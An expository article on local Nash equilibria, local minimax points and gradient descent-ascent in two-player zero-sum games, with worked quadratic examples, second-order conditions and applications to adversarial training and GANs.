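# Local Nash equilibria, local minimax points and the stable fixed points of gradient descent-ascent in two-player zero-sum games

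## The game, the order of play and gradient descent-ascent

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so a single payoff function f(x, y) describes the game. The min-player chooses x from a set X and wants f(x, y) to be small, while the max-player chooses y from a set Y and wants it to be large. Most of the classical theory concerns payoffs that are convex (bowl-shaped) in x and concave (dome-shaped) in y.

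Payoffs in machine learning rarely have that shape, and without it, it is unclear what counts as a solution. When minimising a nonconvex function, one can settle for a local minimum. A game has three natural alternatives, which do not coincide in general: the local Nash equilibrium, the local minimax point, and whatever point the standard training algorithm, gradient descent-ascent (GDA), settles at. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) defined the local minimax point in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* and worked out how it relates to the other two.

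### Two games from machine learning

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, with an alteration too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a classifier err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train against such inputs by choosing the classifier's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, image + δ, label) ],

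where L is the classifier's loss and S the set of permitted alterations. The parameters θ are the min-player's x, and the alterations δ are the max-player's y.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the training data. The payoff measures the discriminator's accuracy. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters y to raise the payoff and the generator's parameters x to lower it. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that this zero-sum version is convenient for theory but trains poorly, because the generator's gradient vanishes once the discriminator confidently rejects its samples. The usual remedy gives the generator a different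 cost, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Simultaneous and sequential play

Suppose first that both players commit at the same moment. The standard notion of solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair (x\*, y\*) with

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x in X and y in Y.

Neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other stands still.

Now let the min-player move first and the max-player see the move before answering. The min-player should expect the worst, so the function to minimise is the worst-case function

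φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

A global minimax point is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which x\* minimises φ over X and y\* is a best response to x\*. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the min-player as leader and the max-player as follower. If the max-player leads instead, the equilibrium is called a global maximin point.

The order of play can change the outcome. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y in [0, 1]. If the min-player leads, the max-player picks the end of the interval farther from x, so φ(x) is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². The min-player's best choice is then x = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1/4. If the max-player leads, the min-player sets x = y and the payoff is 0. This game has no Nash equilibrium.

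Moving second never hurts, and the proof is short. For any x and y,

min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ φ(x).

The left side does not depend on x and the right side does not depend on y, so we can maximise the left over y and minimise the right over x. This gives max min f ≤ min max f for every payoff f.

Minimax theorems give conditions under which max min f = min max f. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, for finite games whose players may randomise, and Maurice Sion published a much broader one in 1958. In a version that covers most uses, X and Y are convex and compact (closed and bounded), and f is continuous, convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x. Then max min f = min max f, and a Nash equilibrium exists. The equality can fail if the domain is not compact. For example, f(x, y) = x + y is convex-concave, but if x and y range over the whole real line then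 min max f is +∞ and max min f is −∞.

A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is both a global minimax point and a global maximin point, as Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) recall in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*. If it is both, then by definition each strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the pair is a Nash equilibrium, then φ(x) ≥ f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) = φ(x\*) for every x, so x\* minimises φ. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the corresponding result for y\*.

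Matching pennies, where the max-player wins if two coins match, shows that a global minimax point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Let x and y in [−1, 1] be each player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails. The expected payoff is then f = xy, and φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) = |x|. This is smallest at x = 0, where every y gives the same payoff, so every pair (0, y) is a global minimax point. Only (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, because for any other y the min-player could lower f by changing x.

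Jin and colleagues argue that machine learning mostly needs the sequential notion. This seems right for adversarial training, since an attacker can study the finished classifier. The answer is less clear for GANs. Their objective has the minimum outside and the maximum inside, which is sequential, yet Goodfellow's tutorial describes the solution as a Nash equilibrium and recommends updating both networks at the same time. The distinction would hardly matter if the payoff were convex-concave on a suitable domain, but neural networks do not give such a payoff.

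### Existence is easy, computation is not

If f is continuous and X and Y are compact, a global minimax point exists, even without convexity assumptions on f, X or Y. For each x, the continuous function f(x, ·) attains its maximum on Y, so φ is well defined. It is also continuous, because f is uniformly continuous on the compact set X × Y. For any ε > 0, a small enough change in x changes f(x, y) by at most ε for every y, and therefore changes φ(x) by at most ε. So φ attains its minimum at some x\*, and f(x\*, ·) attains its maximum at some y\*.

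Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that when the payoff does not depend on y, so that f(x, y) = g(x), the game reduces to minimising g. Finding the point is therefore at least as hard as nonconvex minimisation, which is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for nonconvex minimisation would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

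Elad Hazan's *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation show this for quadratic functions on a box by way of MAX-CUT, a known NP-hard problem. The task there is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Give each node i a number xᵢ in [−1, 1], and let g(x) be the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all links. If every xᵢ is +1 or −1, a link between the groups contributes −1 and a link within a group contributes +1, so

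g(x) = (number of links) − 2 × (number of links between the groups).

Fractional values do not help the minimiser. With the other coordinates fixed, g is linear in each xᵢ, so one can move the coordinates one at a time to an end of the interval without raising g. Minimising g therefore solves MAX-CUT. In a triangle, x = (1, 1, −1) gives g = −1 = 3 − 2 × 2, and a split can separate at most two links.

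Zhang and colleagues list further obstacles on the max-player's side. Even when x\* is known, finding the best answer y\* is NP-hard. Accepting a local best answer instead changes what counts as a good x\*. φ can also have kinks where f has none, as in matching pennies, where φ(x) = |x|.

These are worst-case results, and particular games can be much easier. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the alteration δ from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many distinct local maxima, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a rare alteration with a much higher loss could still exist, but the result suggests that a local answer can be nearly as good as a global one. Together, the hardness results and evidence of this kind make a fairly strong case for studying local solutions.

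### Gradients, Hessian blocks and eigenvalues

Local notions depend on the derivatives of f at a point. The table lists the terms, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | The vector of first derivatives; ∂f/∂x holds those in x, ∂f/∂y those in y | f = x² + 3xy has ∂f/∂x = 2x + 3y and ∂f/∂y = 3x |
| Hessian | The matrix of second derivatives, (A C; Cᵀ B): A holds those in x, B those in y, C the mixed ones | f = −x² + 5xy − y² has A = −2, B = −2, C = 5 |
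| Positive definite, M ≻ 0 | A symmetric matrix with uᵀMu > 0 for every vector u ≠ 0 | (2 0; 0 3), because uᵀMu = 2u₁² + 3u₂² |
| Negative definite, M ≺ 0 | The same with uᵀMu < 0 | (−2 0; 0 −3) |
| Semidefinite, M ⪰ 0 or M ⪯ 0 | The same, with uᵀMu = 0 also allowed | (1 0; 0 0) ⪰ 0 |
| Eigenvalue | A number λ with Mv = λv for some vector v ≠ 0 | (2 1; 1 2) has 3, with v = (1, 1), and 1, with v = (1, −1) |
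| Singular | Having 0 as an eigenvalue, and hence no inverse | (1 1; 1 1) sends (1, −1) to zero |

A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive. A matrix that is not symmetric can have complex eigenvalues. For example, (0 −1; 1 0), which rotates the plane by a quarter turn, has eigenvalues i and −i.

At a stationary point, where both gradients vanish, the Hessian blocks carry the leading information. If x moves by a small u and y by a small v, then f changes by approximately

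½uᵀAu + uᵀCv + ½vᵀBv.

A is the curvature of the objective in the min-player's variable when the max-player's variable is fixed, and B is the curvature in the max-player's variable when the min-player's is fixed. The mixed block C has an effect only when both players move, so it matters much more in sequential play, where the second player reacts to the first.

### The algorithm

GDA repeats one pair of updates:

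x_new = x − η ∂f/∂x(x, y)

y_new = y + γη ∂f/∂y(x, y)

Here η > 0 is a small step size and γ > 0 is the ratio of the max-player's step size to the min-player's. Both gradients are evaluated at the old point (x, y), so the updates are simultaneous. Jin and colleagues write the two step sizes as η/γ and η, which gives the same algorithm with η rescaled. Other papers write the ratio as τ and use the term "timescale separation".

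The updates leave a point unchanged exactly when it is stationary. A stationary point is stable if GDA returns to it after a small disturbance. Gradient descent with a small step lowers its objective at every update, so it cannot cycle. GDA has no such guarantee, because one player's update lowers f and the other's raises it. Jin and colleagues point out that GDA may approach a cycle instead of a point.

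The ratio γ also connects the algorithm to the order of play. For small η, GDA behaves much like an algorithm that takes γ ascent steps in y for every descent step in x. At γ = 1 the two players update at the same rate. At large γ the max-player has nearly finished adjusting to x before x moves appreciably, so it acts much like a follower responding to a leader. For GANs, Goodfellow's tutorial reports that many people advised extra steps for one player, but his own view in late 2016 was that one step each worked best.

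### A family of games with three parameters

Most of the differences between the three local notions already appear when x and y are single real numbers and

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + cxy + (b/2)y².

The numbers a, b and c determine the game f(x, y) = ½ax² + cxy + ½by². Its gradients are ∂f/∂x = ax + cy and ∂f/∂y = cx + by, so the origin is always stationary, and it is the only stationary point unless ab = c². The Hessian blocks are A = a, B = b and C = c, because the factors of ½ cancel the 2s from differentiating the squares.

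If b < 0, the max-player's best answer to x is y = −cx/b, and substituting it gives

φ(x) = ½(a − c²/b)x².

The number a − c²/b is the curvature the min-player faces once the max-player has responded. When x and y are vectors, the corresponding matrix is the Schur complement A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ. If b > 0, the max-player can make f arbitrarily large for every x. If b = 0 and c ≠ 0, the max-player can do this for every x except 0.

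Jin and colleagues use the example f = −x² + 5xy − y², which has a = b = −2 and c = 5. The min-player gains by leaving the origin if y stays fixed at 0, because f(x, 0) = −x², but loses by leaving if the max-player responds optimally, because φ(x) = (21/4)x².

On this family the GDA updates are linear:

x_new = x − η(ax + cy)

y_new = y + γη(cx + by)

In the same instance, one step from (1, 1) with η = 0.01 leads to (0.97, 1.03) when γ = 1 and to (0.97, 1.30) when γ = 10. The best response to x = 0.97 is y = 2.425, so the larger ratio brings y closer to it.

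Quadratic games are a good guide to curvature near a point but a poor guide to whether equilibria exist. Zhang and colleagues prove that a quadratic game on an unbounded domain has a Nash equilibrium whenever it has both a global minimax point and a global maximin point. This fails for the non-quadratic payoff x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. If the min-player leads, it must choose x = 0, since for any other x the max-player can make the payoff arbitrarily large. The payoff is then 0. If the max-player leads, its best choice is y = 0, because the min-player can always hold the payoff to −1/4 − |y| or less by choosing x = 1 or x = −1. The payoff is then −1/4. Both kinds of point therefore exist, but their payoffs differ, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

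## Local Nash equilibria and why they may not exist

The obvious way to localise a Nash equilibrium is to keep its definition and allow both players only small moves. A point (x\*, y\*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there is some δ > 0 such that

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*)

for every x within distance δ of x\* and every y within distance δ of y\*. So x\* is a local minimum of f when the max-player stays at y\*, and y\* is a local maximum when the min-player stays at x\*. Many papers call such a point a local saddle point.

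Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, treat the general case of any number of players, each with their own cost. They use a local definition because players with limited reasoning may only look for improvements nearby, and because checking a Nash inequality over a whole non-convex strategy space is generally intractable.

### Conditions on the derivatives

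Each half of the definition concerns one player and one function, so the tests come straight from ordinary calculus. For a twice continuously differentiable f and a point away from the edge of the domain:

- **First-order necessary condition.** At a local Nash equilibrium, ∂f/∂x = 0 and ∂f/∂y = 0.
- **Second-order necessary condition.** At a local Nash equilibrium, A ⪰ 0 and B ⪯ 0.
- **Second-order sufficient condition.** A stationary point with A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 is a local Nash equilibrium.

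Suppose the min-player alone moves by a small step u from a stationary point. The payoff changes by ½uᵀAu plus higher-order terms, where A is the Hessian of the payoff in the min-player's variables. If uᵀAu < 0 for some u, a short enough step along u lowers the payoff, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. If A ≻ 0, the quadratic term outweighs the rest for every small nonzero u, so the min-player cannot gain from a small move. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the max-player.

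A point that meets the sufficient condition is a strict local Nash equilibrium, which Ratliff and colleagues call a differential Nash equilibrium. If a point meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, second derivatives cannot determine whether it is a local Nash equilibrium. For example, x³ − y² and x⁴ − y² have the same Hessian at the origin, with A = 0, B = −2 and C = 0. The origin is a local Nash equilibrium of x⁴ − y² but not of x³ − y², because x³ is negative when x is negative.

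The mixed block C appears in none of these conditions, because it has no effect when only one player moves. The game x² + cxy − y² therefore has a strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin whether c is 0 or 1,000, and −x² + cxy − y² has no local Nash equilibrium for any c. But c matters a great deal to a min-player who expects the max-player to respond to its move.

### A game with no local Nash equilibrium

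Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = sin(x + y), with x and y any real numbers, to show that local Nash equilibria may not exist even for a very smooth function. Both partial derivatives equal cos(x + y), so the stationary points are those with x + y = π/2 + kπ for an integer k. The second derivatives A = ∂²f/∂x² and B = ∂²f/∂y² both equal −sin(x + y). When k is even, A = B = −1 and the min-player can lower f by changing x, and when k is odd, A = B = 1 and the max-player can raise f by changing y. Neither case satisfies A ≥ 0 ≥ B, which a local Nash equilibrium requires, so f has no local Nash equilibrium and hence no global one.

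The payoff depends only on the sum x + y, and either player can set this sum alone. At any point, at least one player can improve their own payoff with a small step.

The order of play gives a second explanation for the missing global equilibrium. If the min-player leads, the max-player answers with y = π/2 − x and the payoff is 1, so min max f = 1. If the max-player leads, the payoff is −1. A global Nash equilibrium cannot exist across such a gap. Write ψ(y) = min over x of f(x, y) for the counterpart of φ when the max-player leads. Then (x\*, y\*) is a global Nash equilibrium exactly when

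x\* minimises φ, y\* maximises ψ, and φ(x\*) = ψ(y\*).

One direction holds because a Nash equilibrium is both a global minimax and a global maximin point, as proved earlier. The other direction uses the inequality ψ(y\*) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ φ(x\*), which always holds. If ψ(y\*) = φ(x\*), all three values are equal, so each strategy is a best response to the other.

A local Nash equilibrium can exist despite the gap. If the players must choose x and y from the closed interval [0, 2π], min max f and max min f are still 1 and −1, but the corner (0, 2π) is a local Nash equilibrium because the min-player can only increase x, which raises sin(x + 2π), and the max-player can only decrease y, which lowers sin y. The curvature test does not apply at this corner. If x and y are angles instead, so that 0 and 2π are the same choice, the domain has no edge and no local Nash equilibrium exists.

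The quartic game x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy has no global Nash equilibrium, because its min-max value is 0 and its max-min value is −1/4. It has no local Nash equilibrium either. Its derivatives are x³ − x + y in x and x in y, so the origin is the only stationary point. The second derivative in x there is A = −1, so x = 0 is not a local minimum when y = 0.

### Which quadratic games have none

For f = ½ax² + cxy + ½by², the second derivatives are the same everywhere and there are no higher-order terms. The necessary condition is therefore also sufficient, and a stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when a ≥ 0 ≥ b. The game has no local Nash equilibrium if

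a < 0 or b > 0, whatever the value of c.

If a < 0, the min-player gains by moving away from the origin, and if b > 0, the max-player does. So three of the four sign combinations of a and b have no local Nash equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for vectors, with linear terms allowed. A quadratic game on the whole space has a local Nash equilibrium exactly when A ⪰ 0 ⪰ B and a stationary point exists, and every stationary point is then a global Nash equilibrium. If A has negative curvature in even one direction, the game has no local Nash equilibrium, which is a severe restriction when x has many coordinates.

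The running example f = −x² + 5xy − y² therefore has no local Nash equilibrium, even though x = 0 is the best choice for a min-player who moves first, giving min max f = 0. If the max-player moves first, the min-player can make f arbitrarily negative for every y, so max min f = −∞.

The quadratic example shows that games without local Nash equilibria are not rare accidents, because it still has none after small changes to the payoff. If we add any smooth function whose second derivative in x stays strictly between −2 and 2, the second derivative of the new payoff in x is still negative everywhere, so no point satisfies the necessary condition. In this respect the example is more convincing than sin(x + y), whose stationary points form whole lines. Adding 0.01(x² − y²) to sin(x + y) creates a strict local Nash equilibrium at (−50, 50), where x + y = 0, both gradients vanish, A = 0.02 and B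 = −0.02.

### Randomised strategies

One natural response is to let the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, while a pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies such that neither player can improve their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever X and Y are compact and f is continuous, without assuming convexity. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, so the best responses to any given distribution form a convex set, which is non-empty because X and Y are compact and f is continuous. Glicksberg extended Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps to infinite-dimensional spaces and used it to show that some pair of distributions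 are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, the minimax equality follows, so it makes no difference which player announces a distribution first.

The games above have simple mixed equilibria. "Half each" means that the player picks each of the two values with probability 1/2.

| Payoff and domain | min max f | max min f | Min-player's strategy | Max-player's strategy | Expected payoff |
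| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin(x + y), angles | 1 | −1 | 0 or π, half each | 0 or π, half each | 0 |
| −x² + 5xy − y² on [−1, 1]² | 0 | −1 | −1 or 1, half each | 0 | −1 |
| x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy on the plane | 0 | −1/4 | −1 or 1, half each | 0 | −1/4 |
| (x − y)² on [0, 1]² | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, half each | 1/4 |

In the second row, for instance, the min-player's coin toss between x = 1 and x = −1 makes the 5xy term average to zero. The expected payoff is −1 − y², so the max-player's best response is y = 0, and against y = 0 the payoff −x² is lowest at x = ±1. The domain in the third row is not compact, so Glicksberg's theorem does not apply, but an equilibrium still exists.

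Other games need far more complicated distributions. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses a family of test games with an equilibrium on K + 1 evenly spread points, for any whole number K. In another of its games, the equilibrium strategy spreads over all of [0, 1], so no finite set of points can reproduce it. A draw from it is at most t with probability (4/π)·arctan(√t).

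Exact equilibria can even be impossible to compute. *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Peng and Peng, 2026) shows that the existence of mixed equilibria is equivalent to weak König's lemma over a weak base theory that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. The lemma states that every infinite tree of binary strings has an infinite path. The equivalence holds even for zero-sum games on the unit interval whose payoffs are power series with rational coefficients that converge everywhere. Some computable infinite trees have no computable path, so some of these games have a computable payoff but no computable equilibrium. The base theory is enough to prove that approximate equilibria on finitely many points exist, so in general an algorithm can only aim for those.

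### Approximating a mixed equilibrium with N copies of x

Jin and colleagues show how to reduce the search for an approximate mixed equilibrium to an ordinary sequential game. Replace the single x by N copies, and let the payoff be the average

F(x₁, …, x_N, y) = (1/N)·[f(x₁, y) + … + f(x_N, y)].

Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a move of length r changes the payoff by at most Lr. Suppose also that no two points of X, and no two points of Y, are more than D apart. Let V be the expected payoff at the mixed equilibrium and d₂ the number of coordinates of y. Their Theorem 35 states that there is a constant k such that, if

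N ≥ k·d₂·(LD/ε)²·log(LD/ε),

then min max F ≤ V + ε. In other words, N well-chosen points do almost as well for the min-player as the best distribution.

The proof uses random sampling:

1. Draw x₁, …, x_N independently from the min-player's equilibrium distribution. For a fixed y, the expected value of f(xᵢ, y) is at most V. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average exceeds its expectation by ε/2 or more, and the bound is exp(−Nε²/(4L²D²)).
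2. Cover Y with small balls of radius ε/(2L). About (2LD/ε)^d₂ of them are enough. Because f is Lipschitz, controlling the average at the centres controls it everywhere, up to another ε/2.
3. Add the failure probabilities over all the centres. Once N reaches the stated size, the total is at most 1/2, so at least one draw of N points works for every y at once.

The same construction with copies of y gives the max-player's half, and the two halves together form an ε-approximate mixed equilibrium.

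The new game can be much larger than the original. If x has d₁ coordinates, the min-player in the new game controls N·d₁ numbers, which grows like d₁d₂. Following the constants through the proof with LD/ε = 10 gives N of roughly 1,200·d₂. With 1,000 coordinates on each side, that is about 1.2 million copies of x, or 1.2 billion variables instead of 1,000. This many copies is sufficient but not always necessary, and the games in the table need at most two. But the theorem gives no way to tell in advance which games need only a few copies, and the enlarged problem still requires finding a global minimax point, which is NP-hard in general.

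Arora, Ge and colleagues had made a similar argument for GANs in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017). If the discriminator has p parameters and the generator can concentrate its output near any chosen point, a mixture of about p·log(p/ε)/ε² generators reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium. A single generator with one more layer can imitate the mixture, but it needs on the order of p² parameters. Both are far too large for the team to have trained, and memory usually limited its mixtures to five components. Five generators and five discriminators scored 7.72 on a standard measure of image quality, against 7.34 for a single pair of about the same total size. This suggests that small mixtures help somewhat, but it is weak evidence about the equilibrium in the theorem.

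Randomising also changes the game, because the max-player must respond to the distribution without seeing the draw. This is harmless for a GAN, since a generator produces random samples anyway. In adversarial training, the defender must keep several classifiers and pick one at random after the attacker has committed to an alteration. An attacker who learns which classifier is in use is back in the original sequential game.

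### The case against local Nash equilibria, and for them

Jin and colleagues object to local Nash equilibria both because they may not exist and because the definition assumes simultaneous play, ignoring who moves first. In the running example, the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium because the min-player can gain by deviating while the max-player stays put. If the min-player moves first, however, the max-player's response turns that gain into a loss. Similarly, sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium but does have local minimax points, the sequential counterpart.

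This objection seems right if the order of play is known, since a local Nash equilibrium is then more than one needs. But a local Nash equilibrium is a local solution whichever player leads, which is useful for GANs, where people disagree about whether the game has a leader. Jin and colleagues prove that every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, and by symmetry it is also a local maximin point. Conversely, any point of both kinds is a local Nash equilibrium, because y\* is locally a best response to x\* at a local minimax point and x\* is locally a best response to y\* at a local maximin point. A strict local Nash equilibrium is also stable under GDA at every step-size ratio γ, so nobody has to tune γ to keep the algorithm there.

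Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020), in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*, prove that in almost all zero-sum games, in a topological sense, any local Nash equilibrium is strict and isolated, and persists under small smooth changes to f. Strict equilibria need not be isolated in games that are not zero-sum. For example, Ratliff and colleagues describe a game in which the two players have costs u²/2 − uv and v²/2 − uv, and every point with u = v is a strict equilibrium.

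In a zero-sum game, a local Nash equilibrium with A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 is always isolated. Suppose the Hessian sends some vector (u, v) to zero, so that Au + Cv = 0 and Cᵀu + Bv = 0. Multiplying the first equation by uᵀ and the second by vᵀ gives uᵀAu = −uᵀCv = vᵀBv. The left side is at least 0 and the right side at most 0, so u = 0 and v = 0. The Hessian is therefore invertible, and by the inverse function theorem there is no other stationary point nearby. Mazumdar and Ratliff write in their abstract that almost all zero-sum games "admit" such equilibria, but their theorem covers only equilibria that exist, and the quadratic games with a < 0 have none.

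Researchers still use both notions. The algorithm in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) targets a class of local minimax points, whereas the one in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) targets points where no player can gain to first order by moving alone. The second target makes sense for games with many players, which may have no leader.

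## Local minimax points: the definition and the second-order test

When the max-player moves second, it can respond to the min-player's move, whereas a local Nash equilibrium is defined with the max-player held fixed. Jin and colleagues therefore base their definition of local minimax points on whether a small move by the min-player still lowers the objective after the max-player responds.

### The definition

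A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if there exist a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that whenever 0 < δ ≤ δ₀,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max { f(x, y′) : ‖y′ − y\*‖ ≤ h(δ) }

for every x within distance δ of x\* and every y within distance δ of y\*.

The left inequality makes y\* a local maximum of f when the min-player plays x\*. The right inequality means that if the min-player moves by at most δ, the max-player can respond with a point within distance h(δ) of y\* that makes the payoff at least f(x\*, y\*), so the min-player gains nothing by moving. A global minimax point satisfies the same inequalities with the maximum taken over all of Y. A local Nash equilibrium satisfies them with f(x, y\*) in place of the maximum, because the max-player stays at y\*.

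The requirement h(δ) → 0 keeps the definition local. Without it, the max-player could respond to a tiny change in x by moving to a distant peak of f, so whether a point is local minimax would depend on values of f far from it.

### Why the two radii must be allowed to differ

A simpler definition would use the same radius δ for both players. That works for the running example f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, because the answer y = x gives a payoff of 3x². But suppose we measure the max-player's strategy in units ten times smaller, so that the old y is the new y divided by 10. The payoff becomes

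−x² + 0.5xy − 0.01y².

The best answer is now y = 25x. If |y| ≤ |x|, the max-player gets at most −0.51x², so the origin would fail a test with equal radii, even though only the units have changed. With h(δ) = 3δ, the max-player can answer y = 3x and get 0.41x², so the origin passes. A solution concept should not depend on the choice of units, so the definition must not fix the ratio of the radii.

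A constant ratio is not always enough either. In the game −x² + xy³, a max-player who moves y by at most ε gains at most ε³|x| from the xy³ term, which covers the loss of x² only if |x| ≤ ε³. The origin is therefore a local minimax point with h(δ) = δ^(1/3), but not with h(δ) = Mδ for any constant M. Local minimax points for which some h(δ) = Mδ suffices are called calm. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) extends that class to games where x restricts the max-player's choices.

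Jin and colleagues show that the definition does not change if h must be increasing or continuous. Enlarging the ball around y\* can only raise the maximum on the right-hand side, so one can always replace h with a larger function that has the required property.

### An equivalent form with one small ball

The function h can be awkward to work with, and an equivalent form does without it. For a radius ε > 0, let

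g_ε(x) = max { f(x, y) : ‖y − y\*‖ ≤ ε }.

The function g_ε is the worst-case function φ with the max-player confined to a small ball of radius ε around y\*. For continuous f, Jin and colleagues prove that (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point exactly when y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, ·) and, for some ε₀ > 0, x\* is a local minimum of g_ε for every ε in (0, ε₀]. Zhang and colleagues later removed the continuity assumption.

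Suppose the original definition holds, and fix a small ε. Choose δ so small that h(δ) ≤ ε. For every x within δ of x\*, the max-player has a reply within h(δ) of y\*, and hence within ε, whose payoff is at least f(x\*, y\*). So g_ε(x) ≥ f(x\*, y\*). Since y\* is the best reply to x\* among nearby points, f(x\*, y\*) = g_ε(x\*), and x\* is a local minimum of g_ε.

For the converse, suppose that for each small ε the point x\* minimises g_ε over all x within some distance q(ε) > 0. Given δ, let h(δ) be slightly larger than the smallest radius ε for which q(ε) ≥ δ. The max-player can then answer any move of length δ by moving at most h(δ). As δ → 0, h(δ) → 0, because q(ε) is positive for every small ε and δ eventually falls below it.

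In the running example the max-player's best answer y = 2.5x fits inside the ball when |x| ≤ 0.4ε, and g_ε(x) = 5.25x² there. For larger |x| the max-player stops at the edge of the ball, and

g_ε(x) = −x² + 5ε|x| − ε².

g_ε(x) stays at or above zero until |x| reaches about 4.79ε. With ε = 0.1, the min-player cannot gain by any move up to 0.479, but moving to x = 0.5 lowers the payoff to −0.01. So x = 0 is a local minimum of g_ε for every ε > 0, but the interval on which it is the minimum shrinks with ε.

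Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough to check any sequence of radii that shrinks to zero. Suppose x\* minimises g_ε over some neighbourhood for one value of ε. Enlarging the ball cannot lower g_ε(x) at other points x, while g_ε(x\*) stays equal to f(x\*, y\*) as long as y\* remains the best response in the ball. So x\* still minimises g_ε over the same neighbourhood at the larger radius. The same argument shows that the choice of norm does not matter.

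In their interpretation, the min-player does not know exactly where near y\* the max-player will end up, so it protects itself against every answer in a small ball around y\*. The max-player needs no such protection because it knows x\* and only has to respond to it well.

### The first-order condition

At a local minimax point away from the edge of the domain, both gradients of f vanish. For y this is immediate, since y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, ·). For x, let the min-player make a small move u, and let v be the max-player's best answer within the permitted radius. Then

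0 ≤ f(x\* + u, y\* + v) − f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x\* + u, y\* + v) − f(x\*, y\* + v).

The second inequality holds because f(x\*, y\* + v) cannot exceed f(x\*, y\*). The right side is the change in f from moving x alone, which is approximately the x-gradient at (x\*, y\* + v) times u. As u shrinks, so does v, and this gradient approaches the one at (x\*, y\*). The x-gradient at (x\*, y\*) times u is therefore non-negative to leading order for every small u. Since this also holds for −u, the gradient must be zero.

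This proof needs h(δ) → 0. Global minimax points can fail the test. In matching pennies, f = xy, the global minimax points are the points (0, y), but the x-gradient is y, so only (0, 0) can be a local minimax point.

### The second-order test

When x moves by u and y by v from a stationary point, the payoff changes by approximately ½uᵀAu + uᵀCv + ½vᵀBv. Suppose B ≺ 0.

1. For a given u, the best answer makes the derivative with respect to v zero: Cᵀu + Bv = 0, so v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu.
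2. With this v, the mixed term equals −uᵀCB⁻¹Cᵀu and the last term equals ½uᵀCB⁻¹Cᵀu. Together they contribute −½uᵀCB⁻¹Cᵀu.
3. The payoff after the answer has therefore changed by ½uᵀ(A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ)u.

The matrix S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ is the Schur complement. If S ≻ 0, every small move of x raises the payoff after the max-player's best response, so the point is a local minimax point. This response is at most ‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖ times as long as the move of x, where ‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖ is the largest factor by which B⁻¹Cᵀ stretches a vector. So h(δ) = ‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖δ is a valid radius. If uᵀSu < 0 for some u, a short step of x along u lowers the payoff even after the best nearby response, so the point is not a local minimax point.

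The table sets these conditions beside those for a local Nash equilibrium, for an interior point where both gradients vanish.

| | Local Nash equilibrium | Local minimax point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | A ⪰ 0 and B ⪯ 0 | B ⪯ 0 and, if B ≺ 0, also S ⪰ 0 |
| Sufficient | A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 | B ≺ 0 and S ≻ 0 |

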